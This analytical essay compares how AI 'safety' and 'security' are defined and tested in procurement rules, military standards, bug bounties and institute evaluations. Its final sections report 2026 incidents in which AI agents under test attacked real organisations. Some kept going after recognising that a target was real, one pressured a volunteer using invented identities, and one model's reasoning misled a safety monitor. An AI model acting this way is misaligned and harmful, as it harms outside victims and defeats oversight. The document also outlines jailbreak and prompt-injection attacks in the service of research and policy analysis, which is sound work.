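In December 2025 OMB added a memo about political bias, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It carries out the presidential order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Agencies buying an LLM must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, instructions for users, a way to send feedback and a model card or similar document. Model cards often summarise how the developer trained the model, which risks the developer found and how the model scored in tests.

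An agency that wants to know more can ask which outputs the vendor's "safety filters" block, to find out whether the filters distort the model's answers. It can also ask about red-teaming, which in this memo means looking for biased answers. The VA would learn about some risks this way, but the memo does not require it to decide whether the assistant is safe for patients.

### The new contract clause

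The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, put a new AI clause into effect on 19 October 2026. The first draft was titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). By June the title referred to safeguarding *data within* LLM systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The later title is more accurate because much of the clause covers who may handle government data and what they may do with it.

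The clause also mentions safety, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government may run automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers worse. If an update caused the VA's assistant to miss more tumours, the vendor would probably report this as a loss of performance, because "safety guardrails" sounds more like the training that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests.

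The clause allows the government to test for safety but does not require it to, and sets no pass mark. Its national security provisions concern the model's origin and foreign control. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, adds that contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

### FedRAMP and cloud security

If the assistant runs in the cloud, it will normally also need approval from FedRAMP, the government's programme for checking the security of cloud services. In 2025 the programme began to fast-track AI services that meet five criteria, none of which covers the quality of the AI's answers. The service must have business features such as control over who can log in, keep customers' data separate, have demand from at least five large agencies, be available through a GSA contract, and be ready for authorisation within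 two months.

The faster process, FedRAMP 20x, relies on automated checks of "Key Security Indicators". Under the older process, outside assessors examine the service. GSA (2025) described 20x as a way for companies to show their "security posture". The first services to go through its second phase received pilot authorisations on 6 March 2026, and six more providers had them by 27 April, according to FedRAMP (2026).

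A cybersecurity programme can reasonably check only cybersecurity, but a hospital manager who sees "FedRAMP authorised" beside an AI product may wrongly assume that someone has also checked its medical advice.

### British guidance

The British government's general advice is less demanding than OMB's. Its *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles for departments. One is to use AI securely, which includes making it resilient to cyberattacks, and another is to maintain meaningful human control. None of the ten is specifically about safety, and departments are responsible for their own checks.

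The National Health Service (NHS) asks for much more, and its Digital Technology Assessment Criteria have separate sections for clinical safety and technical security. For clinical safety, the supplier must keep a hazard log and write a safety case, and a qualified clinician must oversee the work. The hospital then does its own analysis, because a product that is safe in one clinic may be unsafe in another. For technical security, the supplier provides evidence such as the results of a test in which specialists try to break in.

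An NHS hospital buying the VA's assistant would therefore ask both how it could harm patients and how somebody could attack it, and would expect different evidence for each. The NHS already had a basis for this approach in its clinical safety standards for health software, which follow the same basic logic as the hazard analysis in a chemical plant.

### MIL-STD-882 and the Pentagon's AI policy

The US military has had a method for system safety since 1969, in the standard MIL-STD-882. The current version, 882E, defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness or damage to equipment, property or the environment. It covers mishaps, which are events that cause harm unintentionally. A missile exploding in storage is a mishap, but a missile killing its intended target is not.

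Suppose the army wants a driverless supply truck that uses AI to detect people in its way. Under MIL-STD-882, engineers start with what could go wrong in that particular use. For example, the truck might fail to recognise a soldier kneeling to check a tyre. They rate the accident's likelihood and severity on the standard's grid, then look for ways to reduce the risk. The preferred option is to remove the hazard altogether, perhaps by keeping people out of the yard while trucks move. Next come design changes, such as a lower speed, and safety devices, such as a bumper that cuts the power. Warnings and training come last, because people ignore alarms and forget instructions.

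Under the standard, the rating for software also depends on how much control the software has. If the AI controls the brakes and nobody could step in before a fatal accident, the software gets the highest criticality rating. Engineers then have to analyse its requirements, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. If the AI only advises a driver who can see the soldier anyway, they can do less analysis and testing. This approach fits AI imperfectly, because engineers can learn little from a neural network's code about when it will miss a kneeling person.

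Finally, somebody has to accept the remaining risk. A programme manager can usually accept a low risk, but a high one needs a much more senior official. The procedure leaves a record of which hazards the engineers considered and who decided that the truck was safe enough, though it doesn't guarantee that the truck is safe.

OMB's bias memo lists the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons among the policies for national security systems. The directive's 2023 version requires realistic testing and appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It also refers to MIL-STD-882E for safety and to a separate instruction for cybersecurity. But in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that emphasised speed and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. That wording defines what the military may do with a model but provides no evidence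 of whether the model does it safely.

| Document | Safety in use | Cybersecurity | National security | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB purchasing memo | Tests on the agency's own data | Authorisation to operate | Preference for American AI | The agency |
| OMB memo on using AI | Tests, impact assessment and monitoring for high-impact AI | Some monitoring | Excludes national security systems | The agency, with an internal reviewer |
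| OMB bias memo | Vendor's account of risks | Not its subject | May ask about training abroad | The agency, from vendor documents |
| GSA clause | Right to test, notice of weaker guardrails | Protection of government data | Limits on foreign control | The contractor reports, the government may test |
| FedRAMP | Not its subject | Main subject | Not its subject | FedRAMP, with outside assessors or automated checks |
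| British *AI Playbook* | Human control | A principle on secure use | Not its subject | The department |
| NHS criteria | Hazard log and safety case | Security test results | Not its subject | The NHS buyer |
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests, MIL-STD-882E | Separate instruction | Military use is its subject | Senior Pentagon officials |

### Are buyers mistaking AI companies' words for older standards?

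Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies replaced safety engineering with vaguer ideas but still use its vocabulary, which may mislead military buyers. The evidence is much better for some steps of this argument than for others.

In Starr's account of nuclear power, engineers measure a risk and society decides whether it is acceptable. That decision depends partly on values. For example, many people think it is worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, although the total number of days is the same. Khlaaf and West say no comparable public decision exists for AI, so AI companies have set their own limits. This is largely true of the most advanced models, but MIL-STD-882 already sets out how the army should rate and accept the risk from its truck.

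Khlaaf and West find that AI companies often use the word "safety" for alignment, or for whether a model has dangerous capabilities that someone could misuse, rather than in its engineering sense. The companies' own publications support this.

The meaning of "safety case" has changed in a similar way. Traditionally, a safety case is an argument, based on evidence, that a system meets a limit already set. Khlaaf and West point out that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, instead uses a safety case to help set a target for how robust its safeguards should be. They also criticise safety cases built on the claim that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining such a catastrophe or specifying how unlikely it has to be.

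Researchers who write safety cases for advanced AI have a partial answer, some of it published before Khlaaf and West's paper. In 2024 Geoffrey Irving of the British AI Safety Institute defined a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe within a particular training or deployment context, which is close to the traditional meaning. He described the institute's work as *sketching* cases for models more advanced than those of the time, so he was not offering a finished method of certification. Khlaaf and West acknowledge that some recent work tries to make general safety arguments easier to verify, but say it still lacks concrete limits on risk.

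Their third complaint is that general tests of capability have replaced the analysis of hazards in a given use. In aviation, they point out, regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a "generic" vehicle. A 2024 paper on AI safety cases by Joshua Clymer and colleagues contains a good reply for one kind of risk. If tests show that a model is too weak to help anyone build a biological weapon, it is too weak in every setting, and no one needs to analyse each use.

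That reply doesn't help with the army's truck, because a model that knows nothing about biology could still drive over a kneeling soldier. Limited capability makes misuse less worrying, but it is a hazard in the truck if the model is bad at recognising people. Developers of general-purpose models can't analyse every possible use in advance, so the buyer has to analyse its own.

It is less clear whether buyers have stopped following traditional safety practice. Khlaaf and West's main American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that evaluated generative AI and was replaced by a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They say the task force tested capabilities instead of following traditional safety practice, but they also say few details are available about how the new unit will test systems. MIL-STD-882 remains in force, and one pilot programme does not show that the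 Pentagon has stopped using it.

The claim that changed terminology misleads buyers is a prediction. Khlaaf and West write that the terms "can mislead" the people responsible for managing risk into approving systems with "only a veneer of safety", but they don't identify an official who did this. They do quote one important buyer who was not misled. The US Navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

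The civilian purchasing documents make the mistake possible, though not quite in the way the paper suggests. OMB does not ask for a safety case in any of its three memos, so an agency following them would by default receive a model card instead. That card might be full of test results under the heading "safety", and a busy official could take them as evidence about tumours when they concern biological weapons. Researchers could find out how often this happens by checking whether the evidence in agencies' impact assessments matches the AI's use.

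Khlaaf and West also cite reporting that Israel's military used AI transcriptions and translations of Arabic intercepted in Gaza to help choose targets, although models of this kind were known to be unreliable in Arabic. This is serious evidence that armies deploy AI without enough testing. It doesn't show that AI companies' definition of "safety" was the reason, since an army at war has other reasons to hurry. Their final warnings, that weak military standards will spread to civilian systems and leave the United States worse off against China, are also predictions.

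Their proposed remedy is to agree on limits for risk and to test each system for its intended use, which does not depend on those predictions. The VA would benefit from knowing how many missed tumours are too many, whether or not vendors misuse the word "safety".

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A more public dispute arose over which military uses a supplier may forbid. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed.

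The administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Unlike cancelling a contract, this label stopped other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to bring challenges in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, heard the challenge under a defence procurement law, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the one under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains.

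| Date in 2026 | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Lin suspends the designation | |
| 8 April | | Three judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| August | Judge Lin rules the designation unlawful | |
| 25 September | | The court upholds the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Anthropic called the designation retaliation for its refusal to support mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to *Anthropic Slams Hegseth's Security Risk Label At DC Circ* (Berg, 2026). Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs. He added that officials normally reserve the label for companies from hostile countries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In August Judge Lin found that the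 designation before her was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

The government argued that the company's continuing influence over its models was a security risk. An army that plans an operation around an AI model needs to know that the supplier won't change or restrict it halfway through. According to MeriTalk, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April after weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a conflict.

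In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk covered by the law. Judge Neomi Rao agreed, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

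The courts ruled on different designations, made under different laws. The defence procurement law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law refers to "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company. That may help explain why one designation survived and the other did not, although the California court based its ruling on free speech.

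The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### Confusion or control?

Calling Anthropic a security risk uses the term very broadly and arguably confuses security with safety. Supply-chain laws deal mainly with hidden tampering, such as a foreign spy agency putting a backdoor into a router. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon could read them before signing anything.

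But the government's concern fits an ordinary definition of cybersecurity, which includes integrity and availability. If a supplier can alter or withdraw a model that soldiers depend on, both are at risk, however good the supplier's motives. This argument is weakened by applying equally to most software that suppliers update or run remotely. To single out Anthropic, the Pentagon also had to believe that the company might use that power.

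Anthropic's limits are not entirely about safety either. A ban on fully autonomous weapons is partly about safety, because an unreliable model could kill the wrong people. The objection to mass surveillance concerns privacy and civil liberties, and it would hold even if the surveillance worked as intended and injured nobody.

Clearer vocabulary would probably not have prevented the dispute, because both sides understood that they disagreed about who decides what the military does with Claude. The breadth of the term "security" mattered more afterwards, when the Pentagon treated a disagreement over contract terms as a supply-chain risk and could therefore restrict its contractors as well as its own purchases.

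Civilian purchasing rules have shifted on the same issue. GSA's first draft clause would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose", but the June draft moved away from that. The final clause still overrides a vendor's terms of service where they conflict, while OMB requires agencies to ask for the vendor's acceptable use policy before they buy.

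## How does the choice of word affect what gets tested?

Safety tests of an AI system usually measure how often it fails in expected use, while security tests check whether a determined attacker can make it fail at all. A chatbot can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, so a buyer who is shown a good "safety" score needs to know which kind of test produced it.

### Average-case and worst-case tests

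Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 10,000 harmful requests, worded as ordinary users would word them, and it refuses 99% of them. This is an average-case test, which is useful for predicting what happens across many users. If a million people each send one such request, about 10,000 will get an answer. Halving the failure rate would halve that number.

An attacker needs only one answer and can keep asking. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is:

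1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.366 = 0.634, or about 63%.

| Refusal rate | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost certain |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The first row is the pass mark in China's refusal test. A chatbot would have to refuse 99.99% of harmful requests to keep the chance that at least one in 100 gets through down to 1%. To be 95% confident that the chatbot meets that rate, the developer would need to see about 30,000 refusals in a row.

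The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, but this is rarely true. Suppose the chatbot always refuses nine kinds of harmful request out of ten, and answers the tenth kind 10% of the time. Its average refusal rate is still 99%. Somebody who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times has about a 10% chance of getting an answer, because nine times out of ten they have picked a request that never works. Somebody who picks the weak kind is almost certain to succeed (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ = 99.997%). Attackers look for the weak kind and learn from each refusal, so for a skilled attacker 63% may be much too low.

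Qi and colleagues give a more extreme example, a failure that would happen by accident once in a million times but that an attacker who controls the trigger can cause every time. They also describe the difference mathematically. If L(x) is the harm that results from an input x, the two goals are:

- **Safety:** make the average of L(x) as small as possible over the inputs that people are expected to send.
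- **Security:** make the largest L(x) as small as possible over all the inputs an attacker could send.

Reducing average harm and reducing worst-case harm can lead a developer to fix different things. Suppose a model makes a minor mistake, with a harm of 1, on 10% of inputs, and a serious one, with a harm of 100, on one input in a million. The average harm is 0.1 + 0.0001 = 0.1001. Fixing the minor mistake removes 99.9% of the average harm but leaves the worst case at 100. Fixing the serious one reduces the average by only 0.1% but lowers the worst case from 100 to 1.

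Worst-case results are harder to report than averages. Qi and colleagues write that in security research, a single successful attack is often enough to discredit a defence. A failed attack proves much less, since better testers, or the same testers with another week, might have succeeded. One way around this is to report how much work an attack took. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the British AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its testers got past both models' safeguards against biological misuse, but needed about 10 minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second, which would have discouraged many more people.

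Companies also offer money to people who find weaknesses in their models. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that consistently gets past a model's safeguards across many topics. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) challenged participants to find a single prompt that would make its ChatGPT agent answer every question in a set of ten on biology and chemistry. Both companies used a security method, the bug bounty, to test something they called safety.

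The right test method depends more on the harm than on whether it is labelled "safety" or "security". Average behavior matters most for rude replies, since one more rude reply does little damage, whereas a single answer that helps the wrong person with a biological weapon could be a disaster.

### What a jailbreak is evidence of

The debate over jailbreaks is partly about which test to run. Critics of jailbreak research treated a jailbreak as a safety failure that matters only if the answer is dangerous. On that view, the natural test is to ask specialists whether the answers would help a bomber.

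If a jailbreak is a security failure, the natural test is whether anyone can get past the refusal, whatever the answer contains. Qi and colleagues argue that a jailbreak compromises the safeguard's integrity even if the resulting answer is useless, because the safeguard is supposed to produce a refusal.

A developer who tests only whether a model's answers are dangerous may release a series of harmless models without learning that the safeguards don't work, and then discover it with the first model that can give dangerous information. Testing only whether the model refuses may lead a developer to put as much effort into a filter for swearing as into one for nerve agents. Once a model can give dangerous information, the developer needs both tests, because the risk depends on how easily people can get the information and on what they can do with it.

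The label could also affect who pays for the damage. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American company that built no safeguards might be liable for harm its model caused. If the company had followed best practice and a user deliberately got around the safeguards, a court might find that the user's attack broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also point out that the industry has no settled best practice against such attacks. Qi and colleagues stress that this area of law is still unclear, but these possible arguments give a company a reason to prefer the word "attack".

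They also looked for signs that developers who write about safety neglect security. In the technical report on Meta's Llama 2 models, they counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of which concerned attacks on AI. The counts are weak evidence about testing, because Meta had asked more than 350 people, including cybersecurity specialists, to try to provoke bad answers from Llama 2, and described this work under the heading of safety.

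American authorities had to name security separately in their rules for medical devices, although a broad reading of "risk" should have covered it. A pacemaker that an attacker can reprogram is plainly a risk to the patient. Manufacturers already had to manage the risks of their devices when the Food and Drug Administration told them, in guidance issued in 2014, to consider cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. Qi and colleagues say the extra measures were necessary because the existing rules had not ensured that manufacturers considered security.

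### How red-teaming changed its meaning

In American military exercises during the Cold War, the "red team" played the Soviet side. Cybersecurity companies later used the name for a staged attack on an organisation. A bank might hire a red team to reach its payment system by any route the contract allows, including a convincing phone call to the help desk. Most of the bank's staff don't know about the exercise, so the bank also learns whether anyone notices the attack.

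AI developers began to use "red-teaming" more narrowly around 2022. It now usually means entering prompts to see whether a model produces something harmful. In one early project, researchers at Anthropic collected 38,961 such attempts, mostly from paid online workers. The project didn't test whether someone could get into Anthropic's offices or steal its model. The word has since moved further from its original meaning, and in the White House budget office's memo on political bias it means looking for slanted answers.

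There were good reasons to adapt red-teaming for AI, since a test break-in at a building wouldn't reveal whether a chatbot gives racist answers. But Khlaaf and West count "red-teaming" among the established terms that AI developers have redefined and weakened. Their criticism is most convincing when a company presents prompt testing as evidence of overall security. A company that has paid 500 people to enter prompts has learned something about its model's answers, but almost nothing about whether a thief could copy the weights.

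AI developers also use red-team results differently from other organizations. After a bank's red team gets in, the bank tries to close the route it used and similar ones. Qi and colleagues describe how AI developers collect many prompts from red-teaming and train the model to refuse them. That reduces the average failure rate on a fixed collection of prompts, but attackers can write new ones. Although the testers imitate an adversary, the developer ends up with something closer to an average-case safety measure.

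### What the British and American institutes test

The British and American AI institutes changed their names in 2025. If names determined what gets tested, the institutes should have tested different things afterwards. Five of their main publications allow a rough count of what they tested. In May 2024, the British institute published results for five unnamed models. That November and December, the two institutes jointly published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. After the name changes, the American institute published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, and the British one published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December.

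| Subject | UK, May 2024 | UK and US, Nov 2024 | UK and US, Dec 2024 | US, Sept 2025 | UK, Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biology or chemistry | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Writing software or acting alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bias against groups of people | No | No | No | No | No |
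| Political slant | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wider effects on society | No | No | No | No | Yes |

All five published tests cover hacking, and four cover biology or chemistry. None covers bias against groups of people, not even those published before Britain decided to drop the subject. The British institute had published a small case study of bias in February 2024, so the decision did end some existing work, but bias had never been a large part of its published tests of leading models.

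The British institute's publications discussed wider effects on society only after the institute dropped "Safety" from its name. Its trends report covers political persuasion and people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. The report also deals with loss of control more directly than the 2024 publications did, for example by including tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers.

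The American evaluation changed more. It compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and tested how often they repeated the Chinese government's claims, which fits the institute's new task of examining rivals' AI. It also treated jailbreaks as a security problem. With a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The EU's Code of Practice puts resistance to jailbreaks under safety, so a European company could run the same test and report the result as a safety finding.

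Five publications are a small sample, and both institutes also do unpublished work for companies. The models' abilities had also changed. In May 2024 the British institute found that several models could solve hacking exercises meant for secondary school pupils but struggled with those for university students. By July 2026 it was testing models on simulated company networks, where they could work for many steps. The old exercises would have revealed little about the new models, so the institute would have needed harder hacking tests whatever it was called.

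### Where a report of a flaw goes

Outsiders find many flaws and have to report them to the developer. Software companies have long run "bug bounties", which pay people for reporting security flaws. AI companies have had to decide whether dangerous advice from a chatbot counts as this kind of flaw.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second scheme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that could cause harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Reports of users getting into data or features without permission belong in the older security scheme, while reports of users evading account bans belong in the safety scheme. Staff can move reports between the schemes, so a report filed under the wrong one should still reach the right team.

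The safety scheme covers one kind of attack that most definitions would count as a security problem. An attacker places text where another person's AI agent will read it, and the text tricks the agent into leaking that person's information. OpenAI accepts reports of this attack only if it works at least 50% of the time. A threshold makes reports easier to check, but it applies an average-case standard to an attack. A trick that works 10% of the time would not qualify, even though an attacker who tried it on 100 people could expect about ten victims.

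Other companies divide the work differently:

| Company | Security flaws | Safety problems or abuse | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security scheme | Safety scheme | Outside the public safety scheme, with occasional private contests |
| Anthropic | Bug bounty | Separate email address | Same email address, plus a scheme for hacking-related jailbreaks of one model |
| Google | Combined scheme | Combined scheme | Outside the scheme, reported through the product |

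Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google lists its rewards for abuse and for security in one table, and that a single panel awards the highest amount either category allows. A researcher who calls an abuse problem a security problem, or the reverse, therefore doesn't lose any reward money. But Google still excludes jailbreaks, as OpenAI does with its two separate schemes, so combining the categories did not bring jailbreaks into scope.

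The companies seem to exclude jailbreaks for practical reasons. A programmer can often fix a software flaw with one change, while a model trained to refuse one jailbreak may still fail on a slightly different one. OpenAI says it may reward other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which few jailbreaks do. It also excludes jailbreaks that only make a model swear or repeat what a search engine would find, in line with the critics' argument about harmless answers.

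The classification of jailbreaks varies even within one company. Anthropic's main bug bounty covers infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks. For an earlier "model safety" bounty, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as "a type of vulnerability", the usual word for a security flaw. In 2026 Anthropic opened its scheme for jailbreaks that help with hacking, and noted that there was no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Software flaws have had a common severity scale from 0 to 10 for two decades. A similar scale for jailbreaks might have helped in June, when the US government had to decide how seriously to take a reported way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models.

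The label matters more in American copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around digital locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions. One exemption protects good-faith research into a "security flaw or vulnerability". In October 2024 the Librarian renewed it and turned down a proposed exemption for research into bias and other harmful output from generative AI.

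The exemption can cover a researcher who gets around a lock on recruitment software to find out whether a hacker could change applicants' scores. It probably doesn't cover one who gets around the same lock to find out whether the software favors men, because favoring men isn't normally a security flaw. The exemption mentions safety only as a purpose for which researchers may use their results.

The US Copyright Office advised against the new exemption largely because most of the obstacles researchers described, such as suspended accounts and restrictive terms of service, were not digital locks as the law defines them. The exemption would not have removed those obstacles, and the existing one doesn't stop a company from suspending a security researcher's account either. The current exemptions last until October 2027.

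### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, the tests themselves caused harm. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations.

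In each case, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. Its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
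| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's stolen credentials | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

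The two victims Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

On 30 July Anthropic described the cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and equipment around a model. Anthropic's reasons were that the models had pursued only the task they were given, which was to attack computers, and had been told that nothing was real. It also found it encouraging that the newest of the three models had stopped.

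Anthropic changed its assessment on 9 September, saying that the models had been misaligned in two ways. They had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which it called "biased reasoning", and they had been willing to cause harm to finish a task, which it called "recklessness". Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

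Anthropic's researchers reached this conclusion by restarting the models from different points in the recorded runs and changing the evidence they were given. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model, whose decision to stop had seemed encouraging in July, carried on in most of the reruns. The original result had been luck, and a single run is weak evidence of how a model behaves on average.

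The researchers then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. A program was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than the average in ordinary use. But the program was not searching for the strongest possible provocation, so they are not worst-case results either. The comparison between models is more informative than any one percentage, although Anthropic warns that the exact ranking also depends on how the test was built.

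Anthropic concluded that the configuration error caused the incidents and also exposed a problem in the models that earlier tests had missed. The two explanations lead to different tests. To catch the configuration error, engineers check whether a test environment is cut off from the internet. To catch the problem in the models, they give a model an impossible task and see whether it gives up. Anthropic's earlier tests had never combined a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the target was real.

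The problem in the models also affected one of Anthropic's security tools, a monitor that reads a model's actions and written reasoning to catch sabotage or extreme recklessness. When Anthropic ran it on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

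During a hacking test in July, the British institute AISI gave models internet access deliberately, not through a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out this difference. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). In the worst case, an agent used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

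AISI declared a "security incident" and is analysing it as both a cybersecurity and an alignment problem. Scientific American reported the same test as a "safety evaluation". OpenAI's description changed, as Anthropic's had. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published its first account under the heading "Security" and called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". By 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as misaligned.

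It had also found a cause that a purely technical investigation of the break-in could have missed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the agents rarely gave up. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

### Whose intent?

These cases are hard to classify if one separates safety from security by intent. There was no outside attacker, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular wanted to harm the victims, which suggests a safety failure. But somebody had told the models to attack, and the models chose their targets and took data, which looks like a security breach. Lin and colleagues define security as resilience against intentional attacks, so the classification depends on whether a model can have intentions.

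If an AI model can act intentionally, Opus 4.7's attack was intentional, because it knew that its target was a real company, although it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 said that its targets were simulated. If it believed this, the harm was more like that done by a soldier who fires live ammunition in an exercise after being told it is blank. If it didn't, the attack was intentional. Anthropic's examination of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that it may have been less confident than its statements suggested. The security company whose credentials Mythos 5 used has to decide whether it has had a security breach without knowing what the model believed.

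The direction of harm gives a simpler answer, as it did for Hugging Face. The incident is a safety failure for the company whose system did the harm and a security failure for the victims, regardless of what a model believed.

Victims need to change their passwords whatever the model intended, but intent may still matter for preventing the next incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that two staff members from the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI, trying to understand why its agents had acted as they did. METR now wants AI companies to investigate their most serious incidents by asking which "motives" drove the model and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A model that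 misunderstood its situation may need clearer instructions, while one that understood and carried on needs different training.

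## Should AI standards keep safety and security apart?

Investigators of the 2026 break-ins had to explain both how the models reached real computers and why they continued after reaching them. For such work, an AI standard could keep separate definitions and methods for safety and security, merge the two into one discipline, or let two teams work separately and exchange information at agreed points.

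### The case for keeping them apart

Safety and security engineers rely on different evidence, since past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. In their chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book, Blokland and Reniers attribute this difference to people's goals. Almost everybody wants to avoid an accident, but an attacker's goals are opposed to the defender's. They therefore recommend different tools for security, such as game theory, the mathematics of choosing a move when an opponent can respond.

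*Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly, 2020) adds that safety and security differ in timing and design. Engineers expect a safety case to stay valid until the system or its use changes substantially, but a security argument may need revising whenever somebody discovers a new flaw. Spare components often make a system safer, but they also give an attacker more targets.

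The two professions also disagree about secrecy. In *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, Johnson and Kelly (2019) note that safety engineers value openness, while security engineers sometimes hide information. A detailed public safety case could show an attacker where a system is weakest.

Separate definitions can help even people who want safety and security teams to cooperate. Qi and colleagues want AI risk management to include safety objectives and security objectives explicitly, so that neither is neglected when the two are combined, though they don't insist on one set of definitions.

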